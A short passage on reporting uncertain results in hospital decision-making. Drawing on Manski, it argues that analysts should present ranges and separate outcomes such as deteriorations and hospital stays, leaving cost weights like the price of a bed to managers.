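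The analyst should not decide how to weight different errors or what a bed costs. Manski would leave such values to society and have researchers supply the set of possible truths. A useful report therefore gives deteriorations and hospital stays separately, so that managers who disagree about the cost of a bed can each apply their own figure to the same range.
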